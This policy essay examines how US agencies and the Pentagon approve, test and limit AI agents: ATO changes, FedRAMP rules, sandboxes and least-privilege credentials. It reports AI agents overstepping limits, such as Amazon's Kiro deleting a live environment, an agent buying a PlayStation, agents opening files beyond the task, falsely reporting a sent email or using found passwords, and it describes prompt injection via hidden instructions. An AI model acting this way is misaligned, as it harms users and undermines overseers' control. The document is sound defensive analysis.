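Suppose a civilian agency's authorization to operate (ATO) covers an agent builder that works on uploaded files. An analyst there has an agent that reads inspection reports and drafts a summary. She then adds a connector that lets the agent email the summary to regional managers.

Many of the controls still apply when a staff member builds an agent. The staff member logs in the same way, the files are encrypted in the same government cloud, and the system still records what they type.

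Controls that relied on the employee to move text out of the system no longer work when the agent sends the email itself. She used to read the draft, choose the recipients and press send, so she had a chance to notice that the summary named a whistleblower or that an address belonged to a contractor. Email can also leave the secure cloud, which used to limit where the information could go. A hidden instruction in one of the reports could previously only spoil the summary, but now it might cause the agent to email the report to a stranger.

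Whether anyone has to approve the change depends on who makes it. If the cloud supplier adds the connector to its service, it must follow FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Suppliers needn't report routine changes, such as ordinary patches. They must report "adaptive" changes, such as larger software upgrades, within ten business days after finishing. For "transformative" changes, they must give notice of the initial plans 30 business days before work starts and the final plans ten business days before, with further notices afterwards.

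The email connector would probably count as a transformative change. FedRAMP gives the example of a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as by integrating a new third-party service. The supplier would then give the agency about six weeks' notice, but it wouldn't normally need advance approval. FedRAMP can require that approval as part of a formal corrective action plan. Otherwise, the agency has to decide for itself whether its ATO still stands and whether to leave the connector off.

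If the supplier already offers the connector and an agency administrator turns it on, the supplier hasn't changed anything and has nothing to report, so the agency's own procedures apply. Under CM-4, a control in NIST's catalogue, an agency analyzes the security impact of a change before making it. In October, FedRAMP linked its own change-evaluation rule to this control. The administrator should take the analysis to the authorizing official, who decides whether the change needs a new approval.

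The analyst might only have to tick a box to move her agent from drafting to sending, because an administrator enabled the connector for everyone months ago. Neither the supplier nor the administrator would have changed anything, so nobody would have a reason to tell the official, and the change would not trigger a review.

The administrator's decision to enable a connector therefore matters most. Before enabling an email connector for all staff, the authorizing official should assume that every agent staff build will use it, including the badly made ones. If that risk is too high, the official can limit the connector to a few named agents, or allow it to save drafts but not send them.

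### Thirty days for a new model

An agent can also change without anyone editing it, when the model it runs on is replaced. In the Department of War (2026) memo on AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The memo also tells the department to eliminate "blockers" to processes including ATOs and test and evaluation.

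Hegseth's justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. In AI research the word usually means that a model does what its makers and users intend, which is the natural reading in a memo about AI, but he might have meant agreement among offices.

The officials' case for speed has some merit. Hegseth argues that models are getting "smarter and more robust every day", and if that is right, slow approval leaves staff with an older model that makes more mistakes. Mapes told an intelligence conference that adversaries could overtake the United States if it did not take risks. Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, has described a goal of getting a product to 80%, then finding and fixing what is broken.

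Stanley's approach is better suited to a tool that drafts reports than to an agent with an email account. A user can throw away a bad draft, but may learn what is broken in an agent from someone it has already emailed.

The argument for fresh testing is that a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular job. For example, if the staff directory lists two people called Martin Reyes, the analyst's agent might stop and ask which one she means when it runs on the old model, but on the new model it might choose the one who works on inspections. That is a sensible guess, but it is sometimes wrong. The agent now sends reports that it used to hold back, even though her instructions, its permissions and the ATO haven't changed.

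FedRAMP classes adding a model to an approved AI service as an adaptive change, provided that the supplier doesn't expose federal data to new services. Agencies may therefore hear of a new model up to ten business days after the supplier has added it. This is sensible for data security, because the files stay in the same place under the same encryption. But those controls don't measure what the agent does with the files.

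Courtney sees a similar gap in military testing. He argues that neither the January memo nor the annual defense act makes deliberate attack part of the department's operational testing of AI. A system could pass its performance tests and still fail when someone tries to fool it. He wants testing to include a mandatory stage in which testers attack every model and record the results in a document that stays with the model.

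Thirty days should be long enough to test an update if the tests already exist. An office could keep fifty past tasks, run them through the old and new models, and compare which tools each model called. It is unclear how much of this the Pentagon does. Breaking Defense quotes Malpass, the Pentagon AI official, praising the department's testers for working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability of workflows" that use AI. His description suggests the method is still being developed, although staff had already built 100,000 agents.

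The Pentagon has not always moved at the memo's pace. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in mid-June it planned to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in July. It arrived on 31 August, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the arrival to the end of "months of security testing". A new supplier needs more checking than a new version from an existing one, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly the Pentagon approves updates. But it suggests that security testers can still delay a product that senior officials want.

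### Shared approvals and the waiver board

Hegseth also ordered "rapid ATO reciprocity", meaning that one part of the department accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. This makes sense for a cloud product, because the encryption and the data center are the same whether the Army or the Navy uses them, and checking them twice wastes months.

The local setup can be very different, though. One office might give its agents a folder of published regulations while another connects the same product to medical records. If the second office accepts the first one's approval without reviewing its own data and connectors, it relies on evidence about a safer system. Courtney notes that even within the Army, an ATO for the main office network doesn't carry over to equipment in the field.

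Test results travel badly as well. Courtney gives a hypothetical case in which the Air Force has certified an AI system to predict engine maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start again and would have no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. He proposes a joint board with graded reviews:

- 72 hours of automated checks for low-risk office tools, such as chatbots and administrative automation
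- 15 days for tools that support missions, such as logistics planning, when another service has already certified them
- the full process for safety-critical systems, such as weapons

This would improve on months of repeated work, but the grades depend on the subject of the work and too little on what the system can do. The analyst's emailing agent is administrative automation, so it would go into the 72-hour group along with a chatbot that can't send anything. An extra rule could fix this by moving any agent that can send, delete or change records up a grade.

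To deal with remaining obstacles, Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers to ATOs and testing as "operational risks". Courtney criticizes the board for taking up problems one at a time after they arise, without giving anyone a standard route to approval.

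Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement lawyer, described a more serious problem to WashingtonExec (2026), which is that the memo doesn't mention compensating controls, the substitute safeguards that normally accompany a waiver. For example, a board could let an office skip an outside security test on condition that its agents can only read files until the test is done. That condition would delay some of the risk that an unconditional waiver would accept. She also called 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building up its testing.

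The board's independence is also questionable. The under secretary who runs it receives monthly reports on how quickly the flagship AI projects are moving, so the same office is responsible for speed and for deciding which checks to drop. The memo doesn't require the board to publish its decisions, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what the board has waived.

It is unclear whether the board could waive an ATO altogether. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* traces the definition of an agency's ATO to Circular A-130, which is a White House budget office policy, not a statute. A Pentagon board probably could not set aside White House policy, so it is more likely to waive the department's own rules on testing and paperwork.

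The board can't waive acts of Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), and some require the department to write standards. Courtney lists a cybersecurity policy for AI, due within 180 days of December 2025, that must address prompt injection (text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction). Another provision requires a framework for assessing models, due by June 2027. These duties limit the board less than they appear to, because an office can start using an agent while the department is still writing the framework.

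### AI agents that write the approval documents

Waivers remove steps from the process, and the Pentagon is also trying to speed up the remaining steps. GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* describes a pilot in which AI agents automate parts of the ATO process. Stanley said at a conference in late June that an ATO can take up to two years. He wants AI to do compliance tasks so that people don't have to "type out massive pages of documents every time".

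Much of a security plan is standard text about login rules and data centers, which a language model can draft well, but the model may also describe a control that nobody has installed. For example, it might copy a sentence from last year's plan about an administrator reviewing each agent before its owner shares it, when that setting is off in the new system. An assessor who opens the settings page will catch the error, but one who is short of time and relies on an AI summary of the plan probably won't. The authorizing official will then approve the system on the basis of a review that doesn't take place.

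GovCIO reports no results from the pilot, such as time saved or errors found. The time saved also depends on which step causes the delay. If a system waits four months for an assessor, writing the plan in a day instead of three weeks shortens the process only a little.

### FedRAMP's new rules and NIST's unfinished ones

FedRAMP's new approval route, 20x, takes a different approach to the same paperwork by relying on measurable evidence. Suppliers replace Word and Excel documents with structured files, which software can fill from the live system where possible. This should be more reliable than asking a language model to describe the system, because the files will show when a setting is off.

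The new rules also change what an authorizing official reads. An overview and a record of the supplier's security decisions replace the security plan, because FedRAMP considers a supplier's plans less relevant than what the supplier did. A list of "Accepted Weaknesses" replaces the old list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them. FedRAMP says suppliers mostly used the old list to accept weaknesses for long periods. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, suppliers must now also report quarterly to keep their certification.

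The change is only partly complete. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared 20x open in June, and applications for the three lower classes opened in August. Class D, the highest, had yet to be piloted. It corresponds to the old High grade, and so to the starting point for Level 5. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, with grace periods for some of them. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under Rev5, the old route, on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

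An agency still has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk, considering its data, its connectors and the agents its staff will build. FedRAMP says many people inside and outside government wrongly believed its authorization was a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole federal government.

NIST has been developing material to help with that judgment since 2025. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed ready-made sets of security controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue for particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned sets, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, the only draft on its page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies.

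An official who approves an agent builder today therefore has to choose controls from the general catalogue. One useful control is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. But the official has to work out how to apply that rule to an agent without a finished NIST guide, starting with whether the agent gets its own account or uses its user's account.

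## Where agents are built and tested before they reach real data

Somebody has to run an agent to find out what it does, even after an official has chosen sensible controls for it. Early runs are the most likely to go wrong, so software engineers do them in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from live systems. If a half-finished program deletes every record there, they reset the sandbox and try again.

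An accredited development environment is a sandbox that an official has approved for making government software, with tools for building and testing it. The Pentagon keeps a shared catalog of approved tools and environments called the "enterprise digital arsenal". Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), every part of the department must use the catalog and add to it.

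Inside such an environment, builders choose from models and code libraries that security staff have already checked. They work on made-up data, or on masked data, which is real data with names and other identifying details replaced. Made-up data is safer, but masked data usually exposes more faults, because real records have gaps and misspellings that nobody would think to invent. (Masking can fail, though. A soldier's rank, unit and date of injury may identify him without his name.)

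The environment has no working link to live systems, so an agent's test email goes to a dummy mailbox. It also records the exact instructions, model and software used in each version. Someone must check the test results before the agent is released and reaches real data.

### One agent, two routes

The analyst who wants an agent to compile her inspection report could build it in an environment like this with a developer's help. They would first write down the agent's purpose and what it needs to do: read three folders, look up one name in the staff directory and send one email. Without this list, a tester can't tell a necessary tool call from a strange one.

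They then fill three dummy folders with invented inspections and put two people with the same surname in a dummy directory. When a tester empties the south folder, the agent uses last year's spreadsheet without mentioning it. The developer adds an instruction to stop and ask when a file is missing. They run the tests again on the new version, since a change that fixes one fault can easily cause another.

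Before the agent reaches real data, someone who didn't build it compares its test results with pass marks that the team set at the start. If it passes, the team moves the same version they tested to the live system. When the supplier replaces the model, the team can run the same tests on the new one in an afternoon.

If the analyst goes straight to an agent builder, she will probably try the agent on her real folders, because she has no others. If the report looks right, she shares the agent with her colleagues.

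| | Development environment | Agent builder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the first run | Made-up or masked | Probably the maker's own files |
| Where a test email goes | A dummy mailbox | A real inbox, if the agent can send email |
| What the tester checks against | A written list of tasks and tools | The maker's sense of what looks right |
| Who decides that the agent is ready | Someone other than the builder | The maker, unless an administrator requires review |
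| Time to release | Days or weeks | Minutes |

It makes sense to skip testing for an agent that answers questions about uniforms. Two weeks of testing would be more trouble than the occasional wrong answer, and staff would go back to searching the regulations by hand. If an agent that sends email or changes records is released without testing, its faults may not be discovered until it makes a mistake in real use.

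Captain Hetrick's task force built its cyber agent in a tent beside the soldiers who would use it, then enlisted the cyber officers there to promote it, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. People who knew the work were there to spot bad results, an advantage most agents lack. But MeriTalk doesn't describe a test the agent had to pass before release, and an officer who helped build a tool and now promotes it is a poor choice to judge whether it is ready.

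An agent builder could also include a practice mode with dummy folders and a dummy mailbox. An agent that can send or delete things would have to complete a set of runs there before its maker could share it. This would take the maker perhaps an hour and wouldn't require a developer.

### What the September instruction requires

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed *Accelerated Mission Software* on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It binds the whole department and covers nearly all its software, from programs embedded in weapons to commercial products. Early research projects are exempt until their software goes into operational use.

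The instruction doesn't list who may develop software. It gives small teams authority over technical choices and requires staff in defined software jobs to hold the qualifications for those jobs. "Appropriate members" of development teams must also receive training in the risks of AI-written code. A supply clerk who builds an agent between other duties doesn't have a software job, so these requirements probably don't apply to her.

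A clerk who pastes an AI-written formula into an office app may be responsible for code she can't read. Developers remain "fully accountable" for any code they generate with AI, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to suggest that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. It is unclear whether the clerk counts as a developer.

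The main checks are these:

- Each piece of software needs an inventory of its components and a record of how the team built it.
- Teams must attack their own software continuously or periodically, and independent government testers must do so from time to time.
- AI-written code gets the same review and security testing as code written by hand, and a person must approve AI-made changes to anything critical to security or safety.
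- For each "AI-enabled capability", the organization must work out the risks of that particular use, set measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep measuring afterwards.

The benchmarks matter most for agents, because the other checks could all pass while the agent emails the wrong Martin Reyes.

Under the instruction, teams are to treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates", which seems to conflict with having release gates. Continuous testing is reasonable for software that changes every week, because the results of a single test soon go out of date. But benchmarks that someone must verify before deployment still act as a gate. The sensible reading is that automated tests run after every change, and a bad result blocks the release.

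The instruction requires cloud development platforms to meet only Impact Level 2, which is below the level for controlled unclassified information (CUI). If a team copies real personnel files into a Level 2 sandbox to make its tests realistic, the files are less protected there than in the live system. Made-up test data avoids this problem, but the instruction has no rule of its own on such data.

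It is unclear whether any of this applies to agents made without code. The instruction never mentions AI agents, but its procedures expressly extend to "low/no-code platforms". It defines software as instructions or rules that "allow or cause a computer to perform a specific operation", and a paragraph of English in an agent's instructions box arguably meets that definition.

On a strict reading, each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil needs its own component inventory, build record and benchmarks. Nobody can have intended this for a uniform helper. Officials probably apply the rules to the platform alone, as they apparently do with the authorization to operate (ATO). But then the benchmark rule loses most of its value, because benchmarks depend on the particular use and a general-purpose platform has thousands of uses.

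The instruction doesn't define "AI-enabled capability", so the chief information officer could clarify which agents it covers by defining the term to include any agent that can change something outside itself and exclude those that only answer questions. That would cover the agents that most need testing and exempt a clerk's document helper. Organizations that found this definition unworkable could request exceptions through the instruction's existing process.

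### What to measure before release

The obvious measure is task success, meaning how often the agent does the job properly. To measure it, testers need tasks with known answers, such as past inspection reports that people have already checked. They also need to check the result itself instead of the agent's closing message, because an agent can report that it sent an email when the test mailbox is empty.

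Commercial software can do some of the scoring. ServiceNow's *General guidelines for AI agent and agentic workflow evaluation* describes automated runs that score task completion and tool execution. Customers can create the test sets from activity logs. The company suggests testing the agent manually first. Logs from live work make tests realistic, but they also contain real data, which the team should mask before putting the logs into a sandbox.

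An agent can complete its task and still do things it shouldn't. It might produce a perfect report after opening a folder of disciplinary records it had no reason to read. Testers should log every tool call and compare it with the written list of what the task needs. Breaking Defense mentions a *Wall Street Journal* vending machine whose AI agent bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", which a test that checked only whether the machine had enough snacks would have missed.

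Testers can also check how the agent responds when a tool fails, for instance by deliberately emptying a folder, shutting down the directory or refusing access to a file. The agent should stop and tell the user what is missing. It shouldn't invent the figures, and it certainly shouldn't look for another way into a file after a refusal. A mail server that sends a message but returns an error is a particularly good test, because an agent that tries again will send the deputy director the same report twice.

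Finally, testers have to repeat the same task with the same data, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, warns in a presentation on AI testing that the outputs of complex models are "rarely repeatable".

The number of test runs matters because an agent that passes all of fifty could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at a 2% failure rate, an agent that compiles a weekly report has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in a year, if failures are independent. That is acceptable if a failure leaves a column blank, but much less so if it sends medical records to a stranger.

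### What the Pentagon's testers have published

The fullest public guidance is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems during development. It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves full coverage to future editions, but much of its general advice on machine learning also applies to agents.

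The guidebook's most useful advice is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Testers usually try a spread of conditions and assume the system behaves similarly in between. That works for an aircraft, whose performance mostly changes smoothly with altitude and speed. A machine learning model may handle a ten-page report and a thirty-page one, then fail on a twenty-page one because of an odd footer. According to the guidebook, standard methods therefore make such systems look more predictable than they are.

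Testers have to search for the bad cases, using the result of each test to choose the next. Software can do this automatically, but according to the guidebook, all the tools for it are built for "an accredited simulated test environment", meaning a simulation that officials have accepted as fit for purpose. Someone working alone in an agent builder has no such environment, so she can get an idea of how her agent usually behaves but is unlikely to find its worst behavior.

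The guidebook also notes that people use generative models for tasks the models weren't trained to do. Testers may therefore have to ask which tasks a model is reliable for besides the one they are testing. This question comes up every day when an agent builder is open to 3 million people.

The Pentagon's AI office published four testing frameworks in 2024, including one on how AI works with other systems and one on performance in real operations. The Department of War describes them as groundwork for more detailed guidance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. A Department of War guidebook explains how to fit testing into rapid software development and recommends involving testers early and throughout.

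The frameworks, the manual and the guidebook on AI testing all came out at least a year before Agent Designer reached staff, so they contain no results from its agents. Malpass's praise for the test team remains the main public evidence that anyone is evaluating agent workflows on the platform. In January the Department of War assigned its Enterprise Agents project to produce a playbook for secure agent development, which could fill part of the gap. The shortage extends beyond the military. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) found "limited guidance" anywhere on how to design, test and oversee agents responsibly.

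Auditors have also found a staff shortage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, the month before Agent Designer launched. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. A council meant to share good practice did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said that more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced during that period.

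The division's vacancies make it less likely that an office with a question about testing will find anyone to answer it. They don't prove that testing is poor, because the division doesn't test every agent itself. Separately, GAO listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the difficulties that five agencies, including the Pentagon, face when they buy AI. GAO has also reported deep staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent operational test office, though that work focused on weapon systems.

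### Checking that the sandbox is sealed

All of this testing assumes that the agent can't get out of the test environment. The Department of War requires teams to attack their build tools and the scripts that set up their computing environments, as well as the finished software. But security testers usually look for ways an outsider could break in, and a team testing an agent also has to check whether the agent could escape.

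An ordinary mistake can let an agent in a sandbox affect people outside it. For example, someone might copy the live system to make a test version and forget to disconnect the email. The agent, following its instructions exactly, could then send two hundred regional managers an alarming report about an inspection that never happened.

The team should therefore test the isolation before it tests the agent. A person can log in with the agent's account and try to reach an outside website, the live mail server and a real database. Every attempt should fail and set off an alert that somebody reads. If nobody notices the attempts, the agent shouldn't go in yet. The dummy directory should contain only addresses that don't exist, and the sandbox's passwords should not work outside it, so that a connection left open by mistake does less damage. The team should repeat the check whenever anyone changes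 the sandbox's settings.

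## What an agent is allowed to reach and change

Outside the sandbox, an agent needs an account to open real files and send real email. An agency can let the agent work under the user's account, with all the user's access, or give the agent its own identity with narrower rights.

### The user's account or a separate one

Suppose the analyst who compiles the inspection report has worked at her agency for twelve years. Over three jobs she has gained access to personnel files, old investigations and budget drafts, most of which she never opens. An agent that runs under her account can open them all. If the south folder is empty, the agent may well search those files for the missing figures.

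Inherited access has advantages. The agent works immediately, without setup by an administrator, and it can't open files that the analyst couldn't open herself.

The main drawback of letting an agent use an analyst's account is that nobody can tell afterwards who did what. If the agent deletes a record, the system attributes the deletion to the analyst's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and warns that this creates "accountability gaps". It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it.

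If administrators spent ten minutes setting up a separate identity for each of the 100,000 agents that staff built on GenAI.mil, the job would take about eight people a full year. An agent builder could avoid most of this work by automatically creating each identity with permission to read a few chosen files. Administrators would then need to review only the agents that need more access.

Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, opposes letting agents inherit their users' access. He told a conference in Washington on 21 October, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." According to MeriTalk (2026), he said that today's models aren't mature enough unless an agency has good risk management, has analyzed its networks and has a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. He said his own department has such a zone,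 so his objection is a strong preference, not an absolute rule. This is one official's professional opinion, and MeriTalk reports no test or incident behind it.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

The best-known example of inherited access going wrong is the reported 13-hour outage involving Kiro, the coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

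Deleting and rebuilding is a good way to repair a test system that nobody depends on, but on a live system it makes customers wait until the rebuild is finished.

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change. But Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

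In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and its computing, storage and database services kept running. The company traced the problem to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same issue.

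Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the staff member involved had broader permissions, according to *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Briefly's repost of an Engadget article.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon didn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment, and in both accounts somebody's permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the service by hand, but one who wanted to make a modest change would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service. Permissions that are tolerable for a careful engineer can therefore be too broad for an agent she runs.

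It is less clear whether the outage was part of a pattern. Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* about a second incident involving another of the company's AI coding tools, which Amazon called "entirely false". Outages on Amazon's shopping site led to a similar dispute in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause it.

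Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a sensible fix because it applies to anyone seeking access, whether or not they use an agent. The older two-person rule applied to Kiro, and the operator's permissions apparently let the agent bypass it. Giving Kiro a separate identity, with permission to modify the service but not delete it, could also have helped, because AWS's systems would then have blocked the deletion regardless of the model's reasoning.

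### The overlap of three sets of permissions

A separate identity is safe only if its permissions are right. A useful rule is to allow an agent an action only when the user may do it, the agency has granted it to the agent, and the task needs it. As a formula:

safe access = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ stands for overlap, so the result contains only what appears in all three sets.

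In this invented example, the analyst can open 240 folders. An administrator has given her report agent access to 12 folders of inspection records. She can open nine of these herself, and the other three belong to an investigations unit. This quarter's report needs three of the nine, one each for the north, south and west offices.

| How the agent gets access | Folders it can open | Folders the report doesn't need | Folders the analyst can't open herself |
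|---|---|---|---|
| It inherits all her rights | 240 | 237 | 0 |
| It uses its own grant, with no check on her rights | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| It uses its own grant, limited by her rights | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| It gets the overlap of all three sets | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the agent its own identity, instead of letting it inherit the user's permissions, greatly reduces the number of folders at risk. But without a check on what the user is allowed to see, the agent could reveal information from files the user can't open, which couldn't happen with inherited permissions. The analyst could ask her agent what the investigations unit has found, and it could open the files and tell her.

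The same rule works for email. The analyst may write to anyone in the world, and the agency might let the agent write to anyone on staff, but the task needs only the deputy director's address. If the analyst enters that address when she sets up the task, the agent can't pick someone else with the same surname.

The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* applies similar reasoning to an acquisition specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarizes documents in one store may need to read a specific dataset there. It doesn't need to change records or search the other stores, even if that would make its task easier.

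The task's needs are the hardest of the three to pin down. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in their February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to set least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable". In the analyst's case, the south office may have saved its file in a fourth folder that nobody listed. Because the agent is limited to three folders, it has to stop and tell her that the file is missing. She can then find the file and add its folder for this run, which takes a few minutes but keeps last year's figures out of the report.

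Software outside the model has to enforce the limit. If the model judges what the task needs, an empty folder can lead it to search other folders. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, which sells security products, made this point at the October conference: "You can't expect the model to protect itself." He recommended a gateway that checks what goes into and out of the agent and can cut off its access.

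Many organizations can't yet enforce limits of this kind. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites an analysis by another vendor, Kiteworks, in which 63% of organizations couldn't restrict agents to a stated purpose. Vendors have an interest in finding such gaps, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Even with a perfect overlap, the agent can add up the right figures wrongly, or combine files that are harmless separately into something sensitive. One folder might list inspection dates, another the inspectors' home offices and a third their travel bookings. Together they could reveal which factory is about to get a surprise visit. Booth and colleagues also list as an open question how to determine the sensitivity of combined data and whether the user may see it.

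### From reading a file to sending it outside

Permissions also have to distinguish between kinds of action. Mistakenly reading a folder usually does less harm than mistakenly deleting it, so the two actions should have different controls. The grades of permission below would suit the analyst's agent.

| Tool call | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the north folder | Automatic permission, within the overlap |
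| Draft | Write the report in a private workspace | Automatic permission |
| Change something reversibly | Save a new version of the report to a shared folder | Logging, with the old version kept |
| Change something irreversibly | Email the deputy director, or erase a record for good | Approval by a person for the email; prohibition for the deletion, which the task doesn't need |
| Send outside the organization | Email the report to a contractor | Prohibition, unless an administrator has allowed that recipient and a person approves the message |

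The system should log every call, including reads. The log matters most for reversible changes, because somebody must be able to find them and undo them.

Whether a change is reversible depends on how long it takes to undo. Kiro's change was reversible in the sense that its plan included recreating what it deleted, but customers reportedly still lost the service for 13 hours. The number of changes also matters, since a clerk can easily restore one overwritten record but might need weeks to restore 8,000. An agency could let an agent make, say, twenty changes in a session before it has to ask permission to continue.

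Some tool calls carry more risk than they appear to. A web search sends the search terms outside the organization, even though it seems only to read information. A general tool that runs database commands might read one record or erase the whole table, depending on the text the model writes. Replacing it with several narrow tools is safer, because the agent can have a tool for looking up a record and none for deleting it.

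Too many approval requests could make the agent useless, and people who see dozens a day may stop reading them. This is a good reason to let the agent read and draft without approval. The analyst would then see one request per report, just before the email goes out. An office whose agent sends 500 routine reminders a day would need a different arrangement, such as a fixed message that the agent can't edit and a fixed list of recipients.

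### What happens when a colleague uses the agent

So far the analyst has been both the agent's maker and its user. If she shares the agent, it will also have users whose rights differ from hers.

Because of that difference, performance reviews attached to an award-writing agent could reach the whole office. This could happen without bad intentions, since a clerk who asks the agent for examples of strong work may not realize that the answer quotes a file she wasn't supposed to see.

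Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less, because it doesn't check whose request it is serving. An attacker can exploit this weakness, for example by hiding instructions in a file that the agent reads.

The most reliable fix is to apply the overlap rule to whoever is asking. When the clerk uses the analyst's agent, the system should check the clerk's rights and ignore the analyst's. Different colleagues would then get different results from the same agent, which could cause new errors. For example, a manager who can't open the west folder would get a report without the western figures. The agent should tell him that they are missing, or he may mistake a partial total for the full one.

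A simpler option is to attach only documents that everyone who receives the agent is already allowed to open. This works well for regulations and templates, but less well for files that staff upload by hand, because an uploaded copy may lose the access rules of its original folder. Someone would have to compare those files with the list of recipients, and few makers will do that unless the software prompts them.

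The system also has to recheck a colleague's rights after the agent is shared. Suppose the analyst shares the agent with a colleague in March, and he moves to another department in June. If the system checked his rights only in March, he can still read her files in July. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's blog post, says that official guidance on agents describes a similar failure, in which a system checks permissions once at startup and attackers later exploit the outdated result.

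The potential exposure on GenAI.mil depends on how many agents staff have shared and what they attached, and officials have not released either detail. Breaking Defense notes that a popular agent may have thousands of users in a week. If its maker attached the wrong folder, all of those users could see the contents.

### Credentials that expire

To open a file, an agent presents a credential, usually a long string of characters, that proves it has permission. The quickest kind to set up is a fixed key that works for months or years. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and the system receiving it can't tell that person from the agent. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

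A short-lived credential limits the damage. For the analyst's report, the process could work like this:

1. The analyst logs in with her identity card and starts the task.
2. The agent's software proves the agent's own identity to an authorization server, a system that issues credentials, and shows that the analyst started the task.
3. The server works out the overlap of her rights, the agent's grant and the task's needs.
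4. It issues a token that names both the analyst and the agent, allows reading in three folders, and expires after ten minutes.
5. The file store checks the token before it opens each folder, and records both names.

If the analyst compiles a report every week, ten-minute tokens are valid for a total of less than nine hours a year, compared with all 8,760 hours for a fixed key. An old token that a thief finds in a log will almost certainly have expired.

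Most of the technology for limiting an agent's access already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user, can issue tokens with limited permissions. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes the sender prove it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

Expiring credentials do little to limit an agent's own mistakes, because an agent can delete many files in ten minutes. Narrow permissions are still needed to prevent that. But an agent with access to only three folders might get around those permissions by using a database password it finds in an old text file. NIST warns that agents can use such "orphaned credentials" to gain more access than they were given, so before an office lets an agent read its shared folders, it should search them for passwords.

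Putting both the agent's name and the user's in the token lets investigators trace an action. Suppose a record of disciplinary cases turns up in the inspection report. If the agent used the analyst's account, the log shows only that her account opened the file at 2:14 p.m. An investigator can't tell whether she opened it herself, asked the agent to open it, or knew nothing about it. With both names and a task number, the investigator can see that the agent opened the file while working on the quarterly report, and can then look up what the analyst asked for.

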